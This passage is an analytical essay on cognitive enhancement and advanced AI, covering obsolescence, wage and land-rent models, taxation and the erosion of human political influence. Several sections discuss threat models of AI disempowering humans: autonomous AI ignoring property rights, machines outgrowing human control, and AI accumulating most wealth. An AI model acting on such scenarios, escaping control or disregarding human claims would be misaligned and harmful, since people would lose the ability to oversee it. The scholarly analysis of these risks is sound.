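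The main worry is that early users of an enhancement can stay ahead even after everyone else has it. Suppose an implant lets its first users earn 20 percent more than everyone else for fifteen years, and they save the difference. By the time everyone has the implant, they will have saved three years of ordinary pay, before any interest. The gap in ability closes, but the first users keep their savings, which could be worth far more than the ability after advanced AI arrives.

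How an enhancement affects other people depends on the kind of benefit it brings. A positional benefit comes only from being ahead of others. If a law school has a thousand places and every applicant gains 6 IQ points, roughly the same thousand people get in, and every applicant has paid for nothing. *Biomedical Enhancements*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses similar reasoning to defend enhancement in sport, arguing that a drug gives an athlete an unfair edge only if it is hard to get. That answers the complaint about unfairness, but it also means that when everyone takes the drug, they all risk the side effects without gaining an edge. When only some people have a positional enhancement, they take places that would otherwise have gone to others.

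Other benefits are good in themselves, such as a longer healthy life, and some spill over to people without the enhancement. A researcher with a better memory may find a drug that cures thousands of people. Buchanan's case relies mostly on such spillovers, which are large today because skilled people are scarce. Advanced AI would make many of them much smaller. If machines do the research, the unenhanced gain little from cleverer human researchers. The state also loses much of its economic reason to spread the enhancement, as Harari argues about health and schooling. Positional competition could continue, since machines cannot increase the number of seats in a cabinet or houses on a particular beach. An enhancement that would have helped nearly everyone in 2012 could therefore be more divisive in a world with advanced AI.

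Some benefits to the rest of society might remain. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, 2014) suggests that enhancements could benefit society by making people better citizens. Honest officials and careful voters would still be valuable when machines do the work, as long as people still make some of the decisions. But parents who want to buy their children an advantage are unlikely to put civic virtue first, so the state would probably have to pay for enhancements that promote it.

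Buchanan does not assume that useful enhancements will spread quickly enough by themselves. He, Cole and Keohane propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, created by treaty, to deal with products whose slow spread leaves people in extreme deprivation, shut out of important kinds of cooperation, or under others' political power. The institute would first warn the producer privately, then publicly. If the warnings failed, it could authorise member countries to let other firms make the product for a limited period, possibly as long as ten years. It would pay the owner a fair price, set below what a monopoly could charge. The three expect the threat alone would usually be enough.

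This is a sensible way to deal with an expensive patent, and it might work well for a pill. It would help much less with embryo selection, where the larger cost is often IVF, or with implants that need a surgeon. It would also have to work quickly, because a fifteen-year lead can produce lasting wealth, and several rounds of warnings could easily use up much of that time.

### Sparrow's obsolescence argument

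Sparrow argues that the enhanced would not stay one group for long. He assumes that enhancements become powerful and then improve about as fast as phones and computers do, so that one looks clumsy after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten. Many of the most powerful enhancements can't be replaced. A person can be selected as an embryo only once, and surgery for an implant may damage the tissue that a better implant would need.

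People born a few years later will therefore have greater abilities, which those born earlier can never acquire. People today may spend twenty or thirty years near their peak relative to others. Sparrow thinks that could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, followed by decades of being outclassed. They would compete frantically while they could, then lose the best positions to younger people and regret not having been born later.

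Each family would still have a reason to enhance its child, because an unenhanced child would be even further behind. Families might therefore all choose an enhancement that they would prefer nobody to have. Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race". He concludes that people could rationally support a collective ban on enhancements that can't be updated. He does not claim that any particular technique already meets the conditions.

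Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem for supporters of enhancement, but notes that it doesn't settle the case against enhancement by itself. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that the obsolescence argument rests on speculation about how fast gene editing will advance. Sparrow accepts that the speed matters, and says people might well tolerate obsolescence if enhancements took decades to improve significantly, since each generation already gives way to the next.

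Embryo selection only partly fits his assumptions. The expected gain from selecting among ten embryos rose quickly, from about 3 IQ points in 2019 to perhaps 7 in 2026. But even a perfect polygenic score would give only about 10, so children selected in 2040 could average at most about three points more than those selected now, which would hardly make the earlier children obsolete. Iterated selection and editing have much higher limits, so his argument is stronger for them. An uploaded person might avoid becoming obsolete, if engineers can improve an emulation without replacing the person.

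The argument also assumes that ability largely determines position. Older people run most governments and large companies today, though many younger people think faster and know the technology better. An enhanced fifty-year-old who owns shares in AI companies and sits on influential committees could keep both even if younger people were more capable. The leading group might then be the people who were ahead when the important positions were filled, even if others later surpassed them in ability. If AI is more capable than everyone, it makes every cohort obsolete at the same time.

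### Would free access for everyone solve it?

The most obvious remedy is for the state to offer everyone free enhancement. This looks affordable for embryo selection. If IVF costs $20,000 per birth and the test $6,000, enhancing all 100,000 children born each year in the imagined country would cost $2.6 billion, or $260 per resident. The actual cost would be higher because many IVF cycles do not lead to a birth, but a country rich from advanced AI could pay several times as much.

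Implants would be far more expensive if they needed regular replacement. Sparrow warns that access to an old model would not be enough, so the state would have to keep the whole population near the latest standard. If eight million adults each received a new implant every five years at $50,000 per operation, surgeons would have to perform 1.6 million brain operations a year, at a cost of $80 billion, or $8,000 per resident. Robots might greatly reduce the cost, but patients would still face the risk of repeated surgery.

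Free access would answer the daughter's complaint, though not her mother's. If the benefits were mostly positional, free access would be a poor use of public money, because the state would be paying to leave everyone in the same relative position. It makes more sense to subsidise enhancements that improve health or help other people. The state would also have to decide which abilities deserve funding, which Sparrow considers difficult because citizens disagree about what makes a life go well.

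A ban would avoid the expense. Buchanan and his co-authors doubt that bans work, because nobody can reliably predict which innovations will turn out to be unjust and because research moves to countries with looser rules. Sparrow replies that societies have often declined to develop technologies they could have built, and that most enhancements would require surgeons and doctors, whom states already regulate. Both are probably right, but about different techniques. Britain's rule on embryo scores is weak because a patient can easily send a data file abroad. An implant that needs an operation and regular servicing would be much easier to control.

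Universal access would put pressure on people who would rather refuse. Universal embryo selection would mean that every woman who wanted a child went through IVF, including those who could have conceived without it. Once the procedure was free, a mother who refused could no longer say that she couldn't afford it, and teachers, doctors or her own child might blame her for the result. Schools and employers would design lessons and jobs around the enhanced majority. Even if the law let her refuse, her child could be so disadvantaged that she would have little real choice.

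The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* argues that people who don't want enhancement should let others have it, and that existing institutions can keep the peace between the two groups. That is a reasonable request if refusing remains a workable way to live. The state can help by keeping services usable without an implant and by never making a benefit or a vote depend on enhancement. But it can't stop employers from preferring enhanced applicants without restricting what enhanced people may gain from their abilities. That preference would do much less harm if most people's income no longer came from a job, because they could then refuse an implant without risking their living.

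## How income is divided between enhanced people, unenhanced people and machines

The former bus driver already receives a yearly payment that doesn't depend on having a job and buys twice what her wages did. Whether a country could afford this for 9.8 million people depends on how far wages fall when machines and enhanced people do the work, and on who receives the income that isn't paid as wages.

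### When everyone can gain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) ask when a technology that replaces workers can be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. They begin with an ideal world in which people buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. Everyone would insure against losing their wages to a machine, so some of the inventors' gains would go to the workers who lost income. Real workers have no such insurance because nobody can write a contract about a machine that no one has thought of, and once people have thought of it, insurers charge a high premium because the risk is real. A tax that compensates displaced workers does roughly what the missing insurance would do, so Korinek and Stiglitz don't regard it as interference with an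 efficient market.

Without the insurance, the result depends on how cheaply a state can move money from winners to losers. Suppose a new machine gains its owners 100 and costs workers 60. If a third of the tax is lost because owners hide income or invest less, the state has to take 90 to deliver 60, and the owners are still 10 ahead. If half is lost, the state would have to take 120, which is more than the owners gained, so the machine can't be a Pareto improvement and workers have good reason to oppose it. Even when compensation is cheap, workers may not receive it, and Korinek and Stiglitz call Luddism a rational response from workers who don't receive enough.

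Market failures can worsen the losses from technological progress. When farming became more productive in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, crop prices and farm incomes collapsed. Farmers couldn't borrow enough to move to the cities and could no longer afford what city workers made, so both groups lost. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

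They also admit that hardly any innovation is a Pareto improvement for every person, since even a good invention hurts the inventor's competitors. So they apply the test to broad groups. This is practical, but the unenhanced could break even as a group while some of them lost nearly everything.

### Why land matters

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, adding a machine worker raises output but lowers the wages of existing workers, because labour is more plentiful. Owners of capital gain exactly what those workers lose. Investors then build more capital, and wages can return to their old level if investors can build enough of everything that workers need to do their jobs. Human workers' share of total income still shrinks towards zero, but only because the machines produce so much more.

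Wages don't recover if production also needs a fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can expand, such as land. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes economic history in these terms. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and people multiplied until wages were barely enough to live on. Industrialisation then made labour the scarce input, and the average return to labour rose about twentyfold. With advanced AI and good robots, factories could produce labour too, so it would no longer be the scarce input.

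A simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that

output = land^0.3 × effective labour^0.7

where effective labour counts a machine or an enhanced person who does the work of ten unenhanced people as ten. The exponents mean that landowners receive 30 percent of income and labour receives 70 percent. At first, unenhanced people do all the work and own no land. Enhanced people and machines then raise effective labour 100-fold.

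Output rises about 25-fold, since 100^0.7 is about 25. Labour's share is divided among 100 times as much labour, so an unenhanced person's wage falls to about 25 percent of its old level. If output was originally 100, the unenhanced used to earn 70 and now earn about 18, while land rent has risen from 30 to about 754. A tax of about 7 percent on that rent would raise the 52 needed to restore the unenhanced to their old income, which would then be about 2.8 percent of total income.

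By the Pareto standard this is a success, since landowners keep about 701 after tax, up from 30. But if the 200,000 enhanced people in the imagined country owned all the land and machines, their average income would be about 1,700 times that of an unenhanced person. The state would have to tax land rent at about 19 percent to give the unenhanced twice their old wages, as the bus driver receives, without any of them working.

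People do not earn much from enhancement alone in this economy. A unit of work pays a quarter of what it did, so an enhanced person has to do four times as much to earn the old wage. Seven extra IQ points would not raise anyone's output nearly that much. Someone who did the work of ten people would earn two and a half times the old wage, while an unenhanced landowner who never worked would be 23 times richer after tax.

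The required tax changes as machines and enhanced people multiply.

| Effective labour | Output | Unenhanced wage | Tax on land rent that restores unenhanced income | Unenhanced share of all income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.2 times | 72% | 30% | 32% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 50% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 times | 25 times | 25% | 7% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 13% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

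Korinek writes that a "small sliver" of the new output would be enough to compensate workers. This holds for the later rows, but the tax has to be heaviest near the start, when wages have begun to fall and the economy has barely doubled. Owners might then promise to pay once they are richer, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that workers would believe them.

The example assumes that land keeps a 30 percent share of income, which is high. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources receive less than 5 percent. With a 5 percent share, the unenhanced wage would fall by only about a fifth, and a 5 percent tax on rent would make up the loss. But if businesses couldn't easily use more labour in place of land, land's share would grow and wages would fall further than in the example.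 The example also assumes that customers never prefer a human worker and that nobody invents better methods of production. If inventions made land and labour together four times as productive, the unenhanced wage would return to its old level without any tax.

The most misleading simplification is leaving out the land people live on. Suppose the unenhanced used to spend a tenth of their wages on the land under their homes. That rent is now 25 times higher, or two and a half times their whole restored income. The tax would have to be about 29 percent, not 7, for them to stay where they are and still buy everything else they used to buy. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same point about cities, where rich owners could take the central districts and leave workers with long commutes. A government that measured only what incomes could buy in shops might think it had compensated people who could no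 longer afford to live near their work.

### Merged people and separate machines

Korinek and Stiglitz end by considering two ways intelligence might exceed the human level. People might merge with machines by buying better and better enhancements, or machines might develop separately and pursue their own aims.

If people merge with machines, income becomes more unequal because the rich can buy intelligence. People's intelligence now varies little compared with the gap between humans and the next-closest species, but the richest could become many times more productive than everyone else. They would also have to keep buying enhancements, since other rich people could overtake them. Those who couldn't pay would rely on enhancements in the public domain. If patents lasted twenty years and enhancements doubled in power every ten, the free version would be a quarter as powerful as the newest one.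 If power doubled every five years, it would be a sixteenth as powerful. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this with health care, which some countries treat as a right and others mostly sell. They expect countries to differ as much over enhancement.

Korinek and Stiglitz think economists could treat enhanced people as a separate species of intelligent agent if they got far enough ahead. Unenhanced people would then face much the same competition from enhanced people as from autonomous machines.

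Their account of that competition follows Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow until resources run short. Machines would produce more than people. They would also multiply more cheaply, because computing power keeps getting cheaper while raising a child does not. At first, machines would mostly need things people hardly use, such as silicon, and trade would make people richer. Later, machines would compete for land and energy and push up their prices. The human population could then fall even without starvation, because people might have fewer children if they couldn't afford the space and schooling they wanted for them.

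Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people by forbidding them to sell their land to machines. Someone who owns a house and a field could then keep using them however expensive land becomes. The ban would be needed because machines might be more patient than people and earn more from the land, so they could outbid any human buyer. Energy, unlike land, is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount of it each year. A state could instead pay everyone an income that rose with the prices of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz call the protected human economy a "reservation", and these protections all depend on the machines respecting property rights.

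Enhanced people and autonomous machines would probably affect the unenhanced differently. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines" is possible. In his 2024 paper, he lists services for which people may go on preferring a human, including therapy, childcare, sport and religious ceremonies. Enhanced people with implants would still have bodies and families, so they could keep buying these services from the unenhanced. Uploaded people might need little childcare, and autonomous machines would need none.

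### An economy of copied minds

Uploads fit the idea of a separate species better, because they could multiply as fast as machines. The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of uploads, which he later called "ems", in *If Uploads Come First* (1994).

Suppose an accountant lets a company emulate her brain. The company will keep adding copies of the emulation as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Its competitors do the same, and pay for accountancy falls until it only covers the costs of an emulation. Hanson told Gizmodo that these are the price of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of job. If the hardware costs $1,000 a year, and the company spreads $500,000 of training over 10,000 copies that each work for ten years, the wage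 will be only slightly more than $1,005 a year, which wouldn't feed and house a human accountant.

Enhanced people could therefore be poor. An uploaded accountant who owned nothing would earn only what it cost to keep her running, even though no unenhanced person could match her abilities. Hanson expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short, because those who did would make the most copies of themselves. Finney (2000) wrote in a mailing-list discussion of Hanson's paper that he was still concerned about the uploads' quality of life.

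Unenhanced people would live on what they owned. In a passage that Finney quotes, Hanson says that uploading might reduce the market value of ordinary people's skills but should increase total wealth, so almost everyone could be better off. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), humans are effectively retired, and the economy might double about every month. Investments that kept pace would turn $1,000 into about $4 million in a year. A person with no investments would depend on charity or the state. A bus driver with thirty years of pension contributions might do much better than her daughter, who has no savings.

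Hanson agrees that minimum-wage laws could raise the pay of emulations. But a company could run its emulations on servers abroad, so a country acting alone would probably lose the work.

Wages might also rise for a long time before falling. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage. This makes people in other jobs more valuable, so human wages rise. Once machines do most jobs, they mainly replace people, and wages can fall. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that they will keep rising.

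### Could wages end up higher?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) agrees with Hanson that the value of human work will depend on how much it costs to have a machine do it. But he expects total wages to end up at least as high as they were before advanced AI.

He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. Without more bottleneck work, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit, but the economy can grow without more restaurants. As computing power increases, machines take on all the bottleneck work. People's work still has value because the computing power needed to replace them has other uses. If replacing an accountant takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $50 of output elsewhere, her work is still worth $50,000. Some supplementary work may still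 be done only by people, but only where they earn less than it would cost to replace them.

After that, wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Even with the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would together perform fewer than 10^28, so labour's share of income would be practically zero.

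To argue that total wages can't fall, he imagines a representative 1 percent of workers moving to a zone without AI and returning to their old jobs. They would produce what they produced before AI. If that were more than they contribute outside the zone, an efficient economy would gain by sending them there. So in an efficient economy, they must already contribute, and earn, at least as much as they did before AI.

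The argument works only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need farmland, and the AI economy could outbid it for that land. Restrepo accepts this but replies that the total income from wages, land rent and other sources outside computing would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the land example, the combined total of unenhanced people's wages and land rent does rise, from 100 to about 771. But the unenhanced get only 18 of that before tax because they own no land. Restrepo's reply is correct about people as a whole, but not about those who own no land.

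A rise in total wages also doesn't protect every worker. Restrepo shows that if automation is limited by a lack of better algorithms, a specialist's pay can drop suddenly when machines master the last task that only she and her colleagues could do. If it is limited by computing power, the adjustment is more gradual. In one scenario that Korinek developed with Donghyun Suh, automation is complete within twenty years and growth reaches 18 percent a year, but wages first rise and then collapse before the process is finished. In another, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they recover once businesses have built enough new capital, though a household with a mortgage might be unable to keep up its payments until then.

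### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec and colleagues (September 2026) model an economy that needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, physical capital limits output, and the share of income going to its owners rises towards 100 percent. The share going to human work falls towards zero. So does the share going to AI software, because software becomes so plentiful that it earns little compared with the machines that run it.

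In one of their scenarios, AI systems control their own earnings but respect human property. People and AI both accumulate hardware, and AI does so faster. If people begin with 90 percent of the capital, and theirs grows by 2 percent a year while the AI's grows by 18 percent, people will own about 10 percent after thirty years, even though their capital will have grown by about 80 percent. These growth rates come from two of Korinek's scenarios. People's share can therefore shrink toward zero without anyone becoming poorer, at least until the human and AI economies compete for the same land and energy.

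Inequality among people may rise at first because capital is so unevenly owned. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, US incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and public stock ownership scores more than 0.9. Inequality may fall later because the AI takes over the fastest-growing part of the economy, which would otherwise have made a few people extremely rich. That would make people more equal without making anyone else better off.

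This result also depends on which economy the enhanced people are in. If they stay in the slow human economy, they fall behind with everyone else, and enhancement gives them no partial gain. If they own part of the AI economy, or multiply within it as uploads, their wealth grows by 18 percent a year while other people's grows by 2 percent. The ratio of their wealth to other people's would then grow about 80-fold in thirty years. Growiec and colleagues do not model enhanced people separately, so their finding about inequality doesn't show that unequal enhancement would stop mattering.

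### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about what will be scarce.

| Model | What stays scarce | Unenhanced wages | Who receives most of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Stiglitz, with a fixed factor | Land and natural resources | Fall | Owners of land and resources |
| Hanson | Little that workers supply, since copying is cheap | Fall below what a human needs | Owners of capital |
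| Restrepo | Computing power and human skill | Rise in total, then level off | Owners of computing power |
| Growiec and colleagues | Computers and robots | Shrink to nothing as a share of income | Owners of hardware, possibly AI itself |

The land example can reproduce part of this disagreement. If land's exponent is zero, a 100-fold increase in effective labour raises output 100-fold and leaves the wage unchanged, much as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model when capital can expand freely. If the exponent is above zero, the wage falls. Restrepo's optimism about wages therefore depends mostly on assuming that land and energy won't run short.

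He could be right for decades, because natural resources receive a small share of income today. Businesses can keep building computers and robots for a long time, though the supply of land is fixed. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that technical progress might hold wages up for a while, but that when it slows, land and energy would become the main limits, and wages too low to live on would be "highly plausible". Korinek allows that fusion power, or machines that settle beyond the Earth, could push these limits back. The timing is therefore very uncertain, and the prediction that wages will fall seems right to me only in the long run.

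Hanson and Restrepo disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about hardware. In Restrepo's model, each unit of computing power produces the same output however many units there are, so a person whose work saves a thousand units keeps her value. Hanson expects the hardware for an emulation to become very cheap compared with human food and housing, and human pay for the same work would fall with it. Growiec and colleagues mostly predict shares of income, and their results are compatible with rising wages as long as other income rises faster.

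In all four models, most income goes to owners. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers whether labour might still keep a significant share. But it points out that labour's share could settle below 5 percent or go mainly to a few top entertainers, and in either case most people would still depend on what they owned or what the state paid them.

### What a state could tax

Land is the easiest thing to tax without doing damage, because its owners can't produce less of it or move it abroad. In the land example, its rent also rises for the same reason that wages fall. But a tax office has to separate the value of a plot from the value of the buildings on it, which is difficult in practice. Land rent may also be too small to raise enough tax for many years, if computers and robots become scarce long before land does.

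In that case the state would have to tax hardware or the income from it, which Growiec and colleagues think is among the most effective ways to reduce inequality after full automation. They are much less hopeful about taxes on AI software, such as a charge on the amount of text that models process. These could help at first but would raise less as software's share of income shrank. Consumption taxes could work well during the transition, but they would fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more machines, leaving little consumption to tax.

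Another proposal, which Growiec and colleagues take from the AI Futures Project, is for governments to cap the production of robots and computing power and auction permits to build them. Governments would collect the money before anyone built the machines, which makes evasion harder, and pay it to citizens as a dividend.

How the state pays people matters too. If a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, stayed fixed while the economy grew by 18 percent a year, its share of the economy would fall to about a fifth of its original level within ten years. The law could link the payment to total capital income, but owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. With universal basic capital, everyone holds a claim on the income from capital, so their payments grow automatically as that income grows.

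These claims would reduce inequality permanently only if people couldn't sell them, for the same reason that Korinek and Stiglitz want to limit sales of land. The law would also have to forbid borrowing against them, or lenders would end up with the income. These restrictions would protect the bus driver's daughter from poverty, but also prevent her from selling her claim to buy the implant she wants.

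### Who would collect it, and who could stop it

A country can tax its land on its own. Taxing hardware and profits is harder, since owners can build the next data centre elsewhere or report their profits in a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues mention a partial solution in which a company's contribution depends on its sales within the country, so moving its offices would not reduce what it owes. Beyond that, governments would have to cooperate.

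The land tax would still work if machines left the country. If half the effective labour in the example left, the tax needed to restore unenhanced incomes would rise from about 7 to about 10 percent. A country that never had many machines would be worse off, because it could import AI services that lowered its wages while most of the profits and the increase in land rent went to other countries. Its own taxes could do little about that, and its people would need a share of taxes collected abroad. Rich countries now give some aid, but nothing close to a permanent income for everyone in another country.

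Collecting taxes from autonomous AI would be harder still. Korinek and Stiglitz think people might keep ownership of machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves, for instance by threatening to switch them off, but that if the gap became too large, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Growiec and colleagues add that an AI system that ignored property rights could set human incomes at any level, including zero.

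Even if enhanced people remain in charge and obey the law, they may choose to change it. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that in a democracy with a majority of workers, innovators have good reason to share their gains, because workers might otherwise block the technology. That reason weakens if the unenhanced lose their political leverage, and rich owners could also spend money on resisting the tax. They could easily afford a 7 percent tax, but they would lose nothing economically by abolishing it. An annual payment is especially vulnerable because a parliament can let it shrink by not raising it. Taking away land or capital that people already own would be more conspicuous, though those people would still need courts willing to defend them.

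## How influence is divided and how the unenhanced might be protected

The former bus driver and the other unenhanced people would need to have kept enough influence, and the right kind, to stop Parliament from cutting their payments.

### Three levels of influence

One way to measure influence is to ask what would change if people wanted something different. The bus driver controls her own life if she can move house, change doctors or leave her church when she decides to. She has a share in collective decisions if people like her could change a law or a budget by changing their minds. A single vote almost never decides anything in a country of ten million, so here the test only makes sense for groups. For example, if two-thirds of the unenhanced wanted the payment to rise with land prices, would it do so within a few years? A say in the long-run future means being able to affect things that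 later generations can't undo, such as which goals the most powerful machines pursue or whether copied minds come to outnumber everyone else.

The bus driver can live as she likes but can't change the rule that sets her payment, so she controls her own life but has little say in collective decisions. A country could keep control of its collective decisions and still lose its say in the long-run future. Its citizens might have real control over hospitals, schools and taxes, while companies abroad choose the values of the next generation of machines.

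Control over one's own life is less secure without the other two levels. If banks began requiring an implant to open an account, someone without one would need enough collective influence to get a law passed against it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. People could remain alive and prosperous throughout. The paper adds that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. If AI writes a country's budget, for example, it matters whether people could stop using it and still produce a working budget the following year.

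### Why states and companies look after people

People influence institutions partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Economies, states and cultures have always needed human work and thought to function, so an institution that treated people badly enough would eventually fail. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Nobody has seen a modern economy in which people mattered much less than that, so it is easy to overlook how much being needed protects them.

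AI could remove that protection without a sudden takeover. A company might replace its analysts with AI because its competitors have, and a ministry might automate its case work because machines are faster and make fewer mistakes. Each decision is reasonable, and organisations that hold back tend to lose business or power to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues call the cumulative loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

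Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. Technology companies, for example, gave their engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers were hard to replace. Like Harari, Drago and Laine expect states to spend less on people they no longer need, much as some oil-producing states have neglected people whose taxes they did not need.

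Oil states differ in how widely they share their revenue. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money according to what they believe threatens their rule. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to buy support.

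Oman shows that a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need, but AI could remove the threat that probably encouraged it to do so. Norway is a more hopeful case, because it gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and is still a generous democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most of its revenue still comes from elsewhere. No country has tested whether democratic institutions survive when nearly all the revenue comes from machines.

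The argument from incentives also leaves out affection and principle. Drago and Laine accept that states became kinder partly because of liberal ideas and growing wealth. AI should at least increase wealth. In the imagined country, the first people enhanced as embryos would all have unenhanced parents, and most would have unenhanced aunts and cousins. That would give them a strong reason to keep up the payments for a generation or two, but their great-grandchildren would have a weaker one.

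### Labour, votes, force and culture

Workers have influence beyond the power to strike, which the bus drivers have lost. A company with a bad reputation has trouble hiring good staff, and a benefits clerk can overlook a deadline that someone missed because her husband was in hospital. AI workers would fill the company's vacancies, and an automated benefits office would apply whatever rule its owner chose. Enhanced people would keep this influence only in jobs that machines couldn't do without them.

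The unenhanced make up about 98 percent of the population, so voting is their strongest remaining means of influence. If the enhanced disagreed among themselves, each faction would have a reason to compete for the votes of the unenhanced. But voting might not change the advice that politicians act on. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Voters could dismiss a minister who followed bad advice, but her successor would consult the same systems.

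The payment itself may make citizens' votes less powerful. A government needs the cooperation of citizens whose taxes fund it. If citizens instead depend on government payments, the government can reward supporters and make life difficult for critics. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution solves an economic problem by making people depend even more on the state remaining democratic.

Force is a last resort, but even dictators have had to worry about it, because they depend on soldiers and police officers who have families in the population and may refuse to fire on a crowd. If controlling a country of ten million takes one officer for every hundred people, the government needs a hundred thousand officers to obey. With autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, it might need only a few hundred. AI could also detect a protest while people were still planning it. Control of these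 systems would then matter far more than numbers, and a few enhanced people who had it could ignore everyone else, enhanced or not.

Culture influences what people want. Ideas used to need human minds to spread, and one that ruined its believers usually died out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted so much about it that it entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

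Human culture could flourish in this world and still have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence over the states around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. The bus driver's choir might sing better than ever, but AI companions and news summaries might affect how its members vote much more than the choir does.

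People can sometimes use one kind of influence to restore another, for instance by voting for a law that protects jobs. But companies can also use their money to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and an AI company with a much larger share of the economy could do the same.

### How 90 percent of wealth becomes 6 percent

Wealth gives people influence because owners can pay for campaigns, buy newspapers and decide what companies build. Suppose the unenhanced own 90 percent of the country's wealth and the enhanced own 10 percent, but enhanced people's wealth grows five percentage points a year faster. With continuous compounding, the unenhanced share after t years is

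90 / (90 + 10 × e^(0.05t))

The table also shows how much richer the average enhanced person would be if the two groups stayed the same size.

| Years | Unenhanced share of wealth | Average enhanced wealth, as a multiple of average unenhanced wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5 |
| 25 | 72% | 19 |
| 50 | 42% | 66 |
| 75 | 17% | 230 |
| 100 | 6% | 810 |

The unenhanced lose their majority after about 44 years, even though no one takes anything from them. If their wealth grew by 2 percent a year, they would be about seven times richer after a century. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

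Enhanced people could come to own a growing share of wealth without being better investors. Suppose everyone earns a 7 percent annual return, but the unenhanced have no wages and spend five points of it on living, while the enhanced are rich enough to reinvest nearly all of it. The wealth of the unenhanced would then grow by 2 percent a year, and that of the enhanced by almost 7 percent. If the unenhanced held 90 percent of all wealth, a yearly transfer to them of 4.5 percent of enhanced people's wealth would keep their share from falling.

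The unenhanced could also lose influence before they lost their majority. Their 90 percent would be spread across 9.8 million people, mostly through homes and pension funds. The 200,000 enhanced owners could organise more easily, and they might also manage the pension funds.

### Would enhanced people keep their influence?

The enhanced could lose out in the same way if machines, or companies that no person really directs, accumulate wealth. Suppose the unenhanced begin with 89 percent of wealth, the enhanced with 10 percent and AI with 1 percent. Enhanced people's wealth again grows five percentage points a year faster than unenhanced people's, and AI's grows five points faster still. The enhanced share rises to about 35 percent after 45 years, then falls to about 6 percent after a century, when AI owns 93 percent. Anyone studying the figures during the first few decades would conclude that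 the enhanced were taking over.

Owning a lot at the start does not guarantee keeping power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, but the new fortunes grew faster.

Enhanced people would also slow down any work that AI could do without them, so shareholders could let an enhanced director keep her title but stop waiting for her approval. Uploads could keep pace for longer, but in Hanson's economy of copied minds, most would be too poor to have much influence. The enhanced would probably lose their influence a few decades after the unenhanced, unless the law required human approval for important decisions and the enhanced understood those decisions well enough to refuse.

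### Would people let this happen?

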